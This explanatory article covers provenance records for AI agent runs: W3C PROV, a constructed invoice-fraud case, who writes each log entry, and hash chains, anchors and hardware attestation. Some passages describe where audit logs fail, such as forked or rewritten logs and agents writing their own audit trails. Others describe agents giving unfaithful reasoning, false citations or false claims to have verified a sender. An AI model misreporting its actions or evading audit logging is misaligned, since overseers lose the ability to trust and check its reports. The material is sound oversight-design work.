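# When provenance records can and cannot support trust in an AI agent's decisions

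## What a provenance record of an agent's run contains

A provenance record, or lineage record, is a stored account of the inputs, steps and parties that produced a result. Data engineers keep these records in data-lineage systems so they can trace a wrong figure in a report to its source table. Scientists use them to repeat one another's analyses. In 2025 and 2026, researchers adapted the idea to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can act on someone's behalf, such as by sending an email or paying a bill. The person responsible for such an action was usually not watching when the agent took it, so the record is often the only evidence that person has of what happened.

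The *Provenance XG Final Report* (2010) from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, distinguishes provenance from trust. In the report, trust derives from provenance and other measures of quality, and is typically a subjective judgement that depends on context and use. An excellent record can therefore describe a decision that is not worth relying on. Judging when a record justifies reliance first requires knowing what an agent does and what records its run leaves.

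### Agents, harnesses and traces

A language model only turns text into text. To make it an agent, developers wrap it in a second program, the harness, which runs in a loop. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, some standing instructions, and a list of available tools with the arguments each one takes. The model replies with either an answer or a tool call, a short piece of structured text containing the name of a tool and values for its arguments. The model can't act on a bank account or mailbox itself, so the harness carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt, and sends everything to the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call.

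The program that calls an agent's tools usually also keeps the log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a harness as the code that calls tools for the model and records what happened during the run. In the hosted service that Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes, the log is stored outside the harness so that a new harness can resume the work after a crash. This protects the log against crashes, but the entries still come from the harness, which sends each event to the log as the loop runs.

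The log of an agent's run is called a trace. OpenAI's *Tracing*, a page of developer documentation, divides an agent's session into turns and each turn into spans, with one span per recorded step. In its example, a main agent hands parts of a job to two helpers during a single turn of 1 minute 37 seconds. The trace has 24 spans: three for the agents, eleven for model responses and ten for tool calls. A tool span shows the tool's name, plus the arguments and the result where the system has them. An empty usage count means the number is unknown, not zero. For one common type of tool call, the result panel can be empty because the response is in the call panel.

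A trace may also hold retrieved documents, messages between agents, and reads from and writes to a memory that outlasts the session. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, finds that plain logs preserve the order of these events but often leave out how they connect. For example, a log may show that an agent opened a web page and then sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user's instruction or the model's own reasoning.

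### The PROV model

W3C adopted PROV, a vocabulary for such connections, as a standard in April 2013, well before anyone built agents on language models. *PROV-DM* (2013), which specifies the data model, defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a thing that readers can use to "form assessments about its quality, reliability or trustworthiness".

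W3C's PROV has three types of item. An entity is a thing, real or imaginary, with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity takes place over a period of time and acts on entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, for an entity or for what another agent does. A clerk, a company and a piece of running software are all agents in PROV, so the AI agent is one PROV agent among several.

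Relations connect these items, and each statement of a relation is an edge in a graph. Five relations do most of the work:

| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `used(a, e)` | Activity a made use of entity e |
| `wasGeneratedBy(e, a)` | Activity a produced entity e |
| `wasDerivedFrom(e2, e1)` | Entity e2 owes its existence or content at least partly to entity e1 |
| `wasAssociatedWith(a, ag)` | Agent ag had a role in activity a and some responsibility for it |
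| `actedOnBehalfOf(ag2, ag1)` | Agent ag2 acted as the delegate of agent ag1, who keeps some responsibility |

The edges run from later things to earlier ones, so a reader can start with a result and work back. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of a blogger, Betty, who suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart. She traces the edges back to the government dataset, a list of regions, the step that combined them, and Derek, who did the combining for a chart company. This shows her where a mistake could have entered, but she has to look at the data to find out whether there is one.

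A record can meet the PROV standard while containing almost no information. A generation line may give a time without naming an activity, and a usage line may even omit the entity if it includes something else. PROV lets a writer attach provenance to the record itself but doesn't require it. A record with correct notation can also contain false statements.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adapts the PROV vocabulary to AI agents. Prompts and responses become entities, and each model call or tool execution becomes an activity. Another PROV relation, `wasInformedBy`, links a tool's execution to the model calls it relied on. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) uses much the same mapping, with a tool's arguments recorded as used and its results as generated. A graph improves on a plain log partly by separating a call from its output and linking them with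 an edge. A single log entry, as Wang and colleagues point out, combines the call, its arguments and its result.

Souza and colleagues tried their version on the control software for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An agent there picks the control setting for each layer, and every choice feeds into the next, so one bad choice may affect the rest of the print. They want to use the graph to find out, among other things, which input data led an agent to a particular decision. The usage edges alone show only which data the agent had available.

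### An invoice in eight lines

Take a constructed case. A clerk asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice of 4,200 euros. The agent has the clerk's request, the company's supplier register, which lists a contact and a bank account for each supplier, and an email saying that this supplier's account has changed. It pays the new account. In PROV-N, the notation W3C devised for human readers, the record might look like this:

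```
entity(ex:payment, [ex:amount="4200 EUR", ex:account="new"])
used(ex:pay, ex:request, -)
used(ex:pay, ex:register, -)
used(ex:pay, ex:email, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:payment, ex:pay, -)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:payment, ex:email)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:pay, ex:payagent, -)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:payagent, ex:clerk)
```

The prefix `ex:` marks names that belong to the example. A hyphen marks an optional field left blank, either a time or, in the association line, the plan that the agent followed. The activity `ex:pay` covers the whole run. A more detailed record would split it into the model's replies and the harness's tool calls.

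The harness could log the information in seven of these lines as it ran or fill it in from its settings. The derivation line is different because a person or program had to infer that the account number came from the email. The harness only passed the email to the model and later sent the payment. Under PROV, an activity using one thing and generating another is not enough to establish that the second was derived from the first.

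The eight lines would be exactly the same if a thief had sent the email. Sending a false change of bank details is a common fraud. It is a form of business email compromise, which caused $3 billion in losses in 2025, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

### From the record to reliance

Anyone who points to this record and concludes that the payment was sound is using an argument, most of it unspoken. Written out, it has six premises:

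1. The entries are genuine and unaltered. They come from the writer they appear to come from, and nobody has changed them since.
2. The entries are true.
3. No entry is missing.
4. The listed inputs influenced the decision: without them it would have been different.
5. The instruction and the sources had authority. The clerk had the right to order the payment, and the company accepts the source of the bank details as settling what they are.
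6. The process was competent: the agent drew a reasonable conclusion from what it had.

Therefore one may rely on the decision.

The conclusion permits reliance but does not guarantee that the payment is right, since even a competent clerk with honest papers occasionally makes a bad payment. If a premise is false, the payment may still be right, but the record is no longer a reason to think so. Because the argument needs all six premises, a reader who is 95 per cent sure of each may be only 70 per cent sure that they all hold, if the doubts do not overlap.

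Companies let junior staff pay invoices without an inquiry into each one because, say, the sums are small or the employee has a good history. Reasons like these can also justify letting an agent pay a bill despite a thin provenance record, but they don't make the record any more complete.

The premises are also separate from one another. We can see this by starting from a version of the story in which all six hold and changing one thing at a time. In that version, the supplier really has moved to another bank. Company rules accept a change of account when the notice comes from the contact in the register, the agent checks the notice against the register and finds a match, and the clerk may order payments of up to 5,000 euros.

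Suppose a disk fault destroys the line about the register, and the next morning an administrator who knows what happened retypes it under the harness's name. The record is complete and every line is true, but the retyped line is not genuine because the harness did not write it. A reader who learns of this has to consider which other lines the administrator could have written.

An entry can also be genuine but false. Suppose the harness takes the name of the person giving the order from the login, and a colleague was using the clerk's machine. The last line of the record would then wrongly name the clerk, even though the harness wrote it at the time and nobody has changed it since. The error does little harm here because the colleague has the same payment limit, but an inquiry into who ordered the payment would still identify the wrong person.

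A record can also omit something even when every line in it is true. Suppose the agent also opened a second email, in which the supplier's bookkeeper confirmed the change, and the harness failed to log it. That email would have strengthened the case for paying. But if it had withdrawn the notice instead, the record would contain the same eight lines, so nobody can use them to rule out a withdrawal. Dai and colleagues found a real gap of this kind in SWE-agent, a widely used harness that accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent three at once, the harness rejected the reply and requested a single call. The saved record contained nothing false, but it omitted both the reply and the rejection. Financial auditors already test separately for false entries and missing ones. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) borrows this distinction from the auditing standard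 ISA 315, which separates occurrence, meaning that the recorded events happened, from completeness, meaning that every event was recorded.

Influence is harder to picture because usage lines look like evidence of it. Suppose the mail server compares the sender with the register and stamps the notice as verified, and the agent relies on the stamp. The agent still fetches the register entry, as its instructions require, but it would have paid the same account if the entry had been blank. The line `used(ex:pay, ex:register, -)` is true, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude from it that the agent, rather than the mail server, checked the sender against the register.

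Authority can fail even when the record is accurate. If a thief takes over the supplier's mailbox, the notice comes from the right address and the agent's comparison succeeds. The record accurately describes a run in which the agent followed the rules, but the sender had no authority to say where the supplier banks. The instruction can also lack authority when the sources are sound. If the clerk's limit has been lowered to 2,500 euros and the agent has not been told, the agent is acting for someone who could not order this payment. The delegation line identifies that person but not what they were entitled to order. In W3C's example of a delegation chain, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. All of them are responsible, but PROV does not specify how much responsibility each bears.

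Zhao and colleagues give a constructed example of the same gap. An agent emails a document to an outside press address after receiving a confirmation in its chat interface. The agent's log contains the confirmation, but the authorization server, which issues permissions, has no grant covering the email. Company policy requires a grant that a person has approved beforehand, so the email breaks the policy even if the confirmation was genuine.

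The remaining source of error is the agent's own judgement. Suppose the supplier's notice is honest and says the account will change on 1 January, but the agent misapplies it and pays the new account in November. The record is still genuine, true and complete. The email came from the right source and influenced the payment, and the clerk was within the limit. The derivation line is also correct, because the account number came from the email. PROV has no relation for whether an input gives good reason for an output. Wang and colleagues had to add two relations, Support and Contradict, because both depend on comparing the contents of two items, while PROV's relations describe how one thing came from another. An auditor can find this error only by reading the date in the email.

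## Who wrote each part of the record

The writer of an entry is the person or program that produced it, and is often not the one the entry describes. For example, the last line of the invoice record is about the clerk, but the harness wrote it, taking the name from a login. A reader can trust the harness's entry about which email it passed to the model and still doubt its entry about who was at the keyboard.

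A single graph can have several writers. Unlike the rest of the invoice record, the derivation line has to come from an auditor, a program that compares account numbers, or the agent itself in a message explaining what it did. The line looks the same in PROV notation whichever of them wrote it, and whether it came from a guess or a careful comparison. This is because W3C deliberately left open how a writer establishes a derivation, treating it as "determined by unspecified means".

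The writer of an edge may also differ from the author of the material it links. If a mail server stamps an email as verified and the harness passes the stamp to the model, the harness writes the edge showing that the model received the stamp, but the mail server wrote the stamp itself. Even a harness that makes no errors can therefore log a false stamp.

### Where an edge comes from

Wang and colleagues label each edge with its origin, meaning how it came to exist. An instrumented edge is one that the harness or another part of the runtime emitted as the agent ran. A person or model judging the run afterwards adds inferred edges. Declared edges are the agent's own reports, such as a citation in its answer. The survey's vocabulary has nine relations, and the origin an edge can have depends on what it states:

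| Relation | What it states | Possible origins |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The harness supplied an item to a step | Instrumented |
| Generate | A step produced an item | Instrumented |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place, such as a memory slot | Instrumented, inferred |
| Trigger | An item or step caused another step to happen at all | Instrumented, inferred |
| Depend-on | A step would have gone differently without an item or another step | Inferred |
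| Derive | One item's content is a transformation of another's | Inferred, declared |
| Support | One item's content gives good reason for a claim or a step | Inferred, declared |
| Contradict | Two items cannot both be true | Inferred, declared |
| Invalidate | A later item with enough authority makes a claim, memory or planned step unusable | Inferred, declared |

The harness can log Use and Generate because it handles the material itself. It can log a Trigger edge when its own code starts a step, such as a retry after an error, but not when the model starts one in response to something in its prompt. More logging cannot capture whether one text supports another, because that is never an event in the run. Someone has to read both texts and decide. Some parts of the graph are therefore more reliable than others, and Wang and colleagues advise against giving a single accuracy figure for all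 of it.

A fourth label, derived, marks edges that a program computes from the rest of the graph. (It is unrelated to the Derive relation.) Suppose the agent ends its run by telling the clerk that the supplier has a new account. The harness has logged that the email went in and that this message came out, but nobody has judged whether the email supports the message. A program can then add an edge called Support-candidate, which means only that content could have flowed from one to the other. It doesn't add this edge if the graph already has a Support edge between the two, even one that is only declared. An agent's unchecked citation therefore keeps the pair from being flagged as unjudged, and a reader who ignores the origin labels may assume that somebody has checked the citation.

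### Why the agent's own account is the weakest

The same two items can have two Support edges that differ only in origin. Wang and colleagues use this difference to define a citation error, in which the agent declares that a source supports a claim but no judge has found that it does. For example, the agent makes a citation error if it tells the clerk that the new account number is in the supplier register when the register still lists the old one. An attribution gap is the reverse, where a judge finds support that the agent did not cite. A graph without origin labels could not represent either case, because the agent's assertion and the judge's finding would be the same edge.

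Stated reasoning has the same weakness. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this reasoning is more text from the model, not an observation of the computation that produced the decision. As Wang and colleagues point out, a model may cite a passage that played no part in the decision and leave out a stored memory that shaped it. Researchers have measured how often such accounts are unfaithful. If the agent writes "I paid this account because of the email", the harness can accurately log that the model produced the sentence, but the edge that a reader draws from the email to the payment is still declared.

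An agent's explanation of a decision comes from the same model and prompt as the decision itself, so whatever caused a bad decision can also make the explanation unreliable. For example, a fraudulent email that gets the agent to pay a thief can also get it to report that it verified the sender.

Some developers nevertheless ask agents to keep their own records. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts at autonomous research, reproduces the instruction its agents received to keep a log for each session. The log had to list the work completed, the decisions made with the rationale for each, and the exact names of files they created or changed. The researchers kept ordinary traces as well. A reviewer can check the file names against the disk but has nothing comparable for checking the rationale. The researchers also told their writing agent to draw on records of the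 process as well as results, so an agent's description of its own work can end up in the finished paper.

The trade-off is older than language models. In *Issues in Automatic Provenance Collection*, Braun, Garfinkel and colleagues (2006) distinguished observed provenance, which a system collects by watching programs run, from disclosed provenance, which users or applications supply. Their prototype, a version of Linux, recorded which files each process read and wrote. It needed no cooperation from users, but it had no information about what the operations meant, so it had to record everything that might be part of a file's history, including inputs that made no difference. Disclosed provenance was more meaningful, but people could get it only by working in tools that supplied it.

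They wanted both kinds of record. In one of their examples, a biology program records which analysis a researcher ran, and the operating system records which version of the mathematics library the machine had. Someone asking why the same analysis gave different results this week may need both. Software developers already combine the two when a version-control system identifies exactly which lines changed and the programmer writes down why. An agent's trace and its stated reasons fit together in much the same way, except that the agent giving the reasons is usually the one being examined.

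### The invoice record with its origins

The eight lines of the invoice record contain seven edges, since the opening line only describes the payment. Their origins are as follows:

| Edge | Origin | Writer | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| `used`, for the request, the register and the email | Instrumented | Harness | It put each of them in the prompt |
| `wasGeneratedBy` | Instrumented | Harness | It sent the payment call and received the result |
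| `wasDerivedFrom` | Inferred or declared | Auditor, matching program or agent | Matching account numbers, or the agent's own statement |
| `wasAssociatedWith` | Instrumented | Harness | Its settings name the agent it runs |
| `actedOnBehalfOf` | Instrumented | Harness | The login name |

The last two labels go slightly beyond the scheme. Wang and colleagues record who carried out a step as an attribute of that step, and define no relation for one party acting on behalf of another. They leave open whether to add relations for responsibility and authorization.

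An instrumented line is not always more reliable than an inferred one. The delegation line is instrumented but can still name the wrong person. The derivation line, even if inferred, may be very well supported, because only one of the three inputs, the email, contains the new account number. A program that compares digits therefore has good evidence of where the number came from. If the company had already updated the register, the number would appear in both places and the comparison would not show which was the source. Readers can use a line's origin to work out where to look for a mistake, which will be in the software or something it relied on if the line is instrumented, and in somebody's judgement if it is inferred.

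Readers also need to know who wrote each entry, because the label doesn't identify the writer. "Instrumented" applies to entries from a harness that the company wrote last week or one that an outside firm maintains, and "inferred" applies to entries by an accountant or a language model.

### Bundles

PROV's own way of recording the writer is the bundle. W3C defines it as a named set of provenance descriptions that is itself an entity. Since PROV can describe the origin of any entity, it can describe the origin of a bundle too. One could split the invoice record like this:

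```
bundle ex:harnesslog
  used(ex:pay, ex:request, -)
  used(ex:pay, ex:register, -)
  used(ex:pay, ex:email, -)
  wasGeneratedBy(ex:payment, ex:pay, -)
endBundle

bundle ex:review
  wasDerivedFrom(ex:payment, ex:email)
endBundle

entity(ex:harnesslog, [prov:type='prov:Bundle'])
wasAttributedTo(ex:harnesslog, ex:harness)
entity(ex:review, [prov:type='prov:Bundle'])
wasAttributedTo(ex:review, ex:auditor)
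```

The relation `wasAttributedTo` ascribes an entity to an agent. PROV uses "agent" broadly, and in this example the agents are the harness and an auditor. The example omits the description of the payment and the two lines about responsibility for brevity.

W3C illustrates bundles with two accounts of the history of a 2011 draft of the PROV specification. One covers the editing and names the editors and contributors. An author might use it in a CV, and the example attributes it to Simon, one of the people it names. The other covers the publication process, including the requests that had to precede publication and the policy that applied. It would help an auditor check that the organisation followed its own rules, and the example attributes it to the organisation. The two accounts don't conflict, but someone asking whether the draft had gone through the proper steps would want the process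 account, and would want to know that it came from the organisation whose procedure was in question.

Merging bundles can hide who wrote what. In another example from W3C, Bob observes the creation of a report, and Alice observes the creation of a second report and its derivation from the first. Each has a bundle. An aggregator merges the two into a new bundle, with a line attributing it to the aggregator and links to the originals. No line inside the merged bundle is attributed to Bob or Alice. A reader must check the original bundles to learn who vouched for the derivation, and has only the aggregator's word for it if those are gone.

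In *Modeling Uncertain Provenance and Provenance of Uncertainty in W3C PROV*, De Nies, Coppens and colleagues (2013) wrote that it is hard to qualify a single statement because most bundles contain many. They proposed attributes that a writer could attach to individual statements. One attribute records the writer's confidence in the statement, from 0 to 1, and another records the statement's type, with values such as human-asserted, machine-generated, complete and trusted. In their example, a document derives from two others. A program asserted one derivation with a confidence of 0.6 and a person asserted the other with 0.9, so software reading the record could keep the person's assertion and reject the program's.

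This vocabulary comes close to the origin labels of thirteen years later, but it doesn't fit agents well. A digit-matching program and an agent reporting on itself would both count as machine-generated. "Complete" means that nothing, such as an optional field, is missing from one statement, not that the whole record is complete. "Trusted" is the oddest value because the writer of a statement can apply it to that same statement. De Nies and colleagues did recognize this difficulty in the case of readers. They left out the reader's own view of whether a statement is true because a reader who recorded it would become another asserter.

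### Corrupted and confidential provenance

A label naming the writer is part of the record, and anyone able to change the record may be able to change the label. Klyne (2012), in *Provide proper discussion of security considerations*, raised security while the PROV working group was still drafting. Klyne argued that provenance is largely about establishing trust and that the group should discuss security where it would get the most review, and suggested a new section in the data model specification. The group closed the issue, and the specification it published the following April has no such section.

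*PROV-AQ* (Moreau, Hartig and colleagues, 2013), a companion note on fetching provenance over the web, does discuss security. It warns that corrupted provenance may lead people or software to "draw inappropriate and possibly harmful conclusions". Auditors use provenance to hold people to account, which makes it a valuable target for attackers. The note recommends tamper-resistant storage, and encrypted connections for any provenance that might inform a decision about trust. It also says that readers have to decide how far to trust a provenance record separately from how far to trust the thing it describes. A digital signature, or the web domain that serves the record, may help them judge the record. Different providers may publish contradictory provenance for the same thing.

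Moreau and colleagues also wanted contributors to be able to correct or conceal provenance before publication, to protect their privacy. That is reasonable for people who write a web page, but an auditor reading a company's record of its agent's payments would want to know whether anyone had corrected or concealed anything in it.

A reader with legitimate access to a record may still be unable to find out who wrote part of it, because the writers' identities may be private. *Securing Provenance* (Braun, Shinnar and Seltzer, 2008) gives the example of an employee who may read her performance review but may not know which colleagues contributed to it. A university applicant, by contrast, often knows who wrote the references but can't read them. Ordinary access controls protect individual items such as files, but in the performance review the sensitive part is the link between a colleague and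 the review. If the employee has only four coworkers, even telling her that four of them contributed reveals who they were.

### The regress

One objection to bundles is that somebody also wrote the lines that attribute them. In the invoice example, the four lines that describe and attribute the bundles lie outside both of them. A third bundle could enclose those lines and name their writer, but the line naming that writer would need attributing too. Even before PROV existed, W3C had observed that statements of provenance can become records with provenance of their own, and that this can continue indefinitely. If trusting any record requires a further record of who wrote it, nobody can ever have enough records to trust the original one.

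The series could instead be circular, as when the harness writes both the log and the line naming the harness as the log's writer. This is no better, because a forger imitating the harness would write the same line.

The usual reply is that the series stops at a party the reader trusts on other grounds. Someone checking a payment against a bank statement does not ask for a record of how the bank produced the statement, because the bank has a reputation, legal duties and customers who complain about errors. Provenance has to start somewhere anyway. Braun, Shinnar and Seltzer point out that an object's history in theory goes back to the Big Bang, but in practice a record begins from some specified state.

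The reply is sound, but it limits what further layers of provenance can do. A new layer helps if its writer is better placed than the writer of the layer below, or if it gives the reader something to check. Bob's report dates from 10:00 and his bundle from 10:30, so a reader can see that he wrote his account half an hour after the event. An honest timestamp would likewise have shown that the administrator retyped a lost line of the invoice record the next morning. But if the administrator also controls the timestamps, the reader has to take the extra layer on trust too.

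### What trust in the recorder rests on

Trust sometimes rests on reputation. W3C suggests that people may have more confidence in data from a respected independent organisation than from a lobby group, and in a calculation by an established software library than by a one-off program. But reputation is little help if someone has broken into the recorder. McDaniel, Butler and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Towards a Secure and Efficient System for End-to-End Provenance* that most provenance systems assumed the computers they observed would report accurately on themselves and had not been compromised. They thought this assumption reasonable only in the most restricted environments, and even there only for a short time.

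McDaniel and colleagues' alternative was a "provenance monitor", a recorder inside the core of the operating system or in separate hardware such as a disk controller. It would have to capture every relevant operation, be protected from the programs it recorded, and be simple enough to verify. Readers would receive evidence of the recorder's identity and condition along with the record. In one design, two computers transfer a file while their disk drives exchange its history through an encrypted tunnel, which stops a compromised operating system from altering the history in transit. The receiving drive checks the file against the history and adds a line for the transfer. The chain of trust ends at the drives, which McDaniel and colleagues openly assume are trustworthy and tamper-proof. This was an early design, with no results to show how well it worked.

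An agent's harness has some of these properties. It carries out the tool calls, so it is well placed to observe them. Keeping it out of the agent's reach is harder. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Ring-0 by Default* that coding agents write their own audit logs and lack a trail that the audited program cannot change. SLSA, a framework for securing software builds, follows the same principle of separation by having the build platform write the provenance.

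The company that runs both the model and the log has access to the log even when the model does not. If the supplier complains that its money went to the wrong account, the harness log is the company's evidence about its own conduct. The clerk's manager, who only wants to know what the agent did, may have good reason to rely on that log, but the supplier has less.

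## What hash chains, signatures and hardware attestation protect

A record has integrity if its entries have not changed since they were written. It can still be false or incomplete. Protecting an entry that names the wrong person preserves the mistake, and an email that the harness left out of an intact log can go unnoticed for years.

Integrity matters because the company that keeps the harness log could edit it before showing it to the supplier. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) surveyed the documentation of eleven agent-tracing tools and found none that uses cryptography to make changes to stored traces detectable.

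### Hashes, signatures and chains

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same digest, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest. Anyone who has kept a file's digest can therefore check later whether the file has changed by hashing it again.

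A digital signature ties a digest to a key. The signer keeps one key of a matching pair private and publishes the other. The signer uses the private key to produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the public key. A valid signature is good evidence that somebody with the private key signed exactly this content. It doesn't show that the content is true, or that the person using the key was its owner.

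If the harness signs each entry separately, someone can still delete an entry or swap two of them, because the remaining signatures stay valid. A hash chain makes each digest depend on everything before it:

h_i = H(r_i ‖ h_(i−1))

Here r_i is the i-th entry, H is the hash function, ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and h_0 is a fixed starting value.

We can work a hash chain by hand if we replace SHA-256 with simple arithmetic. To get each digest, we multiply the previous one by 7, add the entry, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. The starting digest is 0, and the entries are 42 for the clerk's request, 15 for the email and 63 for the payment.

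```
request   h1:  42 + 7 × 0  =  42   remainder 42
email     h2:  15 + 7 × 42 = 309   remainder 18
payment   h3:  63 + 7 × 18 = 189   remainder 92
```

Now someone changes the email's entry from 15 to 16. A reader who repeats the sum gets 310, which leaves 19, but the log has 18. If the editor changes that digest to 19 as well, the payment's digest no longer fits, because 63 + 7 × 19 leaves 2 and the log has 92. Deleting the email fails too, since 63 + 7 × 42 leaves 66. (With this toy function an editor could replace 15 with 112 and get the same digest. SHA-256 prevents that trick.)

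But if someone deletes the payment, which is the last entry, the log still passes the check. The two remaining entries have the correct digests, 42 and 18, and every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. The end of a log is often the part in dispute, as it would be here.

An editor who recomputes every digest after the change also passes verification. The digests 42, 19 and 2 form a valid chain for the altered entries. Computing a hash requires no secret, so whoever controls the log can rebuild the whole chain. Signing the digests stops an outsider from doing this, but not the holder of the key. NovaFabric seals the record of a run with a signature, a timestamp and an entry in an append-only log. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that someone who holds the signing key can still sign a false record, and that no later check will detect it.

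An anchor is a copy or digest of a log's latest state, held by someone who doesn't control the log. Here the anchor would be the number 92, kept where the editor can't change it. Comparing it with the last number in each log would expose both changes, because the shortened log ends in 18 and the rebuilt one in 2.

An anchor can also verify an honest repair. When the administrator in the earlier example retyped a line that a disk fault had destroyed, readers had only the administrator's word that it matched the original. If someone outside the company had held a digest of the log from before the fault, readers could have hashed the repaired log and compared the two digests. A match would have meant that the retyped line was identical to the original.

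### Merkle trees, anchors and timestamps

Checking one entry against the anchor of a plain chain requires every later entry as well, which is slow and exposes records that the reader may have no right to see. A Merkle tree avoids this. The log keeper hashes each entry, then joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the pairing until one digest, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that an entry is one of eight, the keeper supplies three digests: one for the neighbouring entry, one for the neighbouring pair and one for the other half of the tree. The same proof for a log of a million entries needs at most twenty digests.

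Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine a chain, a tree and an anchor in a recorder for AI agents. It places the digest of each entry in the next one and divides the log into epochs of, for example, 100 entries. For each epoch t it builds a Merkle tree with root M_t and computes

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_(t−1))

The epochs therefore form a chain of their own, and a reader will notice if one is missing. The recorder then publishes R_t, which is 32 bytes long, on a public blockchain, but keeps the contents of the entries off it. If the company also encrypts each entry with a separate key, it can show an auditor three entries out of a thousand without revealing the rest.

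An anchor can also go somewhere cheaper than a public blockchain. The company can send a signed digest to its counterparty, have a timestamping authority sign the digest together with the current time, or submit the digest to a transparency log, an append-only Merkle tree that another organisation maintains. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a timestamping authority or a transparency log may be the better choice for two companies that already agree on an auditor. The advantage of a public blockchain is that the parties don't have to agree beforehand on whose log or signature to trust. *Agent Audit Trail* is a draft log format that Sharif (2026) submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. It links its records in a hash chain but has no external anchor.

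A timestamp shows that an entry's digest existed by a certain time, so the entry can't have been written later, but it doesn't show when the event happened. If someone invents an entry on Friday about a payment on Monday, the timestamping authority will give it an accurate Friday timestamp. The delay can alert a reader only if the company timestamped its honest entries sooner.

An anchor also protects only the entries made before it, so anyone who breaks into the machine can still rewrite those made since. At one entry per second, anchoring every 100 entries leaves up to 100 seconds of entries exposed. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 entries at that interval would cost $6,885 on the Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on one of the cheaper networks built on top of it. Reducing the exposure to ten seconds would cost about $23 on the cheaper network. These estimates combine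 processing costs measured on a test network with assumed prices. An operator can also delay anchoring on purpose, and nobody will notice unless someone is monitoring the anchors. And because the anchor is only a digest, it proves that a log existed but can't be used to recover the entries if the company loses them or refuses to hand them over.

### Two logs for two readers

Suppose the company gives the supplier one log and the auditor another. The two logs are identical up to the email and differ after it. The company signed both with its key, and each hash chain is valid, so neither the supplier nor the auditor can find a fault by checking only its own copy.

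The supplier and the auditor can detect whether they were given different histories by comparing their copies of the log. If they hold two different signed digests for the same position, the signatures are evidence that the key's holder endorsed both histories. Each can also check its own copy against a shared anchor, which will match at most one of two conflicting copies.

Two readers need to check their logs against the same anchor, because a company could run two recorders, anchor both, and give each reader a different log with a matching anchor. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore have each recorder publish its identity and the address of its anchors, for instance in a signed statement. If that identity anchors the same epoch twice, the earlier anchor counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. The rule helps only if both readers see the same statement.

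### What the tests found

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the layers on an artificial log of 10,000 entries. They edited, deleted or reordered entries, or forked the log into two versions, at ten positions: eight spread through the interior and the last two. These are the shares of attacks that each set of layers detected:

| Attack | No hash chain | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and anchor |
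|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The 90 per cent figure means that the chain alone detected changes at nine of the ten positions tested. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry held its digest. The researchers deliberately included that entry, which is one of 10,000, so the result does not mean that an edit has a one-in-ten chance of going undetected. The tree caught the change because it had stored a digest of the last entry when the epoch closed.

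The perfect scores for the chain and tree without an anchor apply only to an attacker who changes an entry and leaves the stored root alone. An operator who controls the machine could recompute the chain and tree together, creating a second, internally valid history, called a fork. The bottom row is therefore the best guide to what happens when a company rewrites its own log, and only the anchor detected anything there. The anchor covers only what the recorder had already published. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that detecting the removal of a log's last entries after a break-in requires a copy on another machine.

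In integrity tests, NovaFabric also rejected all three kinds of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried. In ten test scenarios, it recorded every expected model call and tool-protocol call. But it captured only about 65 per cent of the evidence required for the scenarios, because it does not yet record some kinds of event. Its seal covers only what the recorder collected, so it can't make up for the missing evidence.

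An intact entry can be misleading too. In *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a harness marks a step as done only after a separate checking program has entered a verdict in a hash-chained log. Anyone with the files from the run can confirm that every finished step has its verdict. But when Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their own checking programs, they found 47 that could pass even when the thing they were supposed to check was missing. One of them, written to catch invented legal citations, passed an invented citation, and the hash chain would preserve that wrong verdict unchanged.

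### How hardware attestation works

Chains and anchors protect old entries, but not new ones written by someone who has taken over the machine. Bindschaedler and colleagues adopt this limit from much earlier work on secure logs by Schneier and Kelsey. The machine's operator has the same control from the first day. Hardware attestation addresses this by keeping the signing key away from the operator and giving outsiders evidence of which program holds it.

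It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area that recent processors from Intel, AMD and others provide. The processor encrypts the memory of this area and shields it from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. An administrator who can read and change any ordinary program on the machine can't do so with a program inside. The procedure usually goes like this:

1. As the program loads into the protected area, the processor hashes its code and starting data. The resulting digest is the measurement.
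2. The program creates a pair of keys inside the area. The private key never leaves it.
3. An outside party sends a random number, or nonce. The processor puts the nonce, the measurement and a digest of the program's public key into a report, and signs the report with a key of its own.
4. The outside party traces the processor's signature to the chip manufacturer's published keys. It then compares the measurement with the expected value for the approved program, and checks that the nonce is the one it sent, which rules out an old report.
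5. The program signs its log entries with its private key. Since the report vouches for the matching public key, a reader can follow a log entry back to a measured program in a genuine chip.

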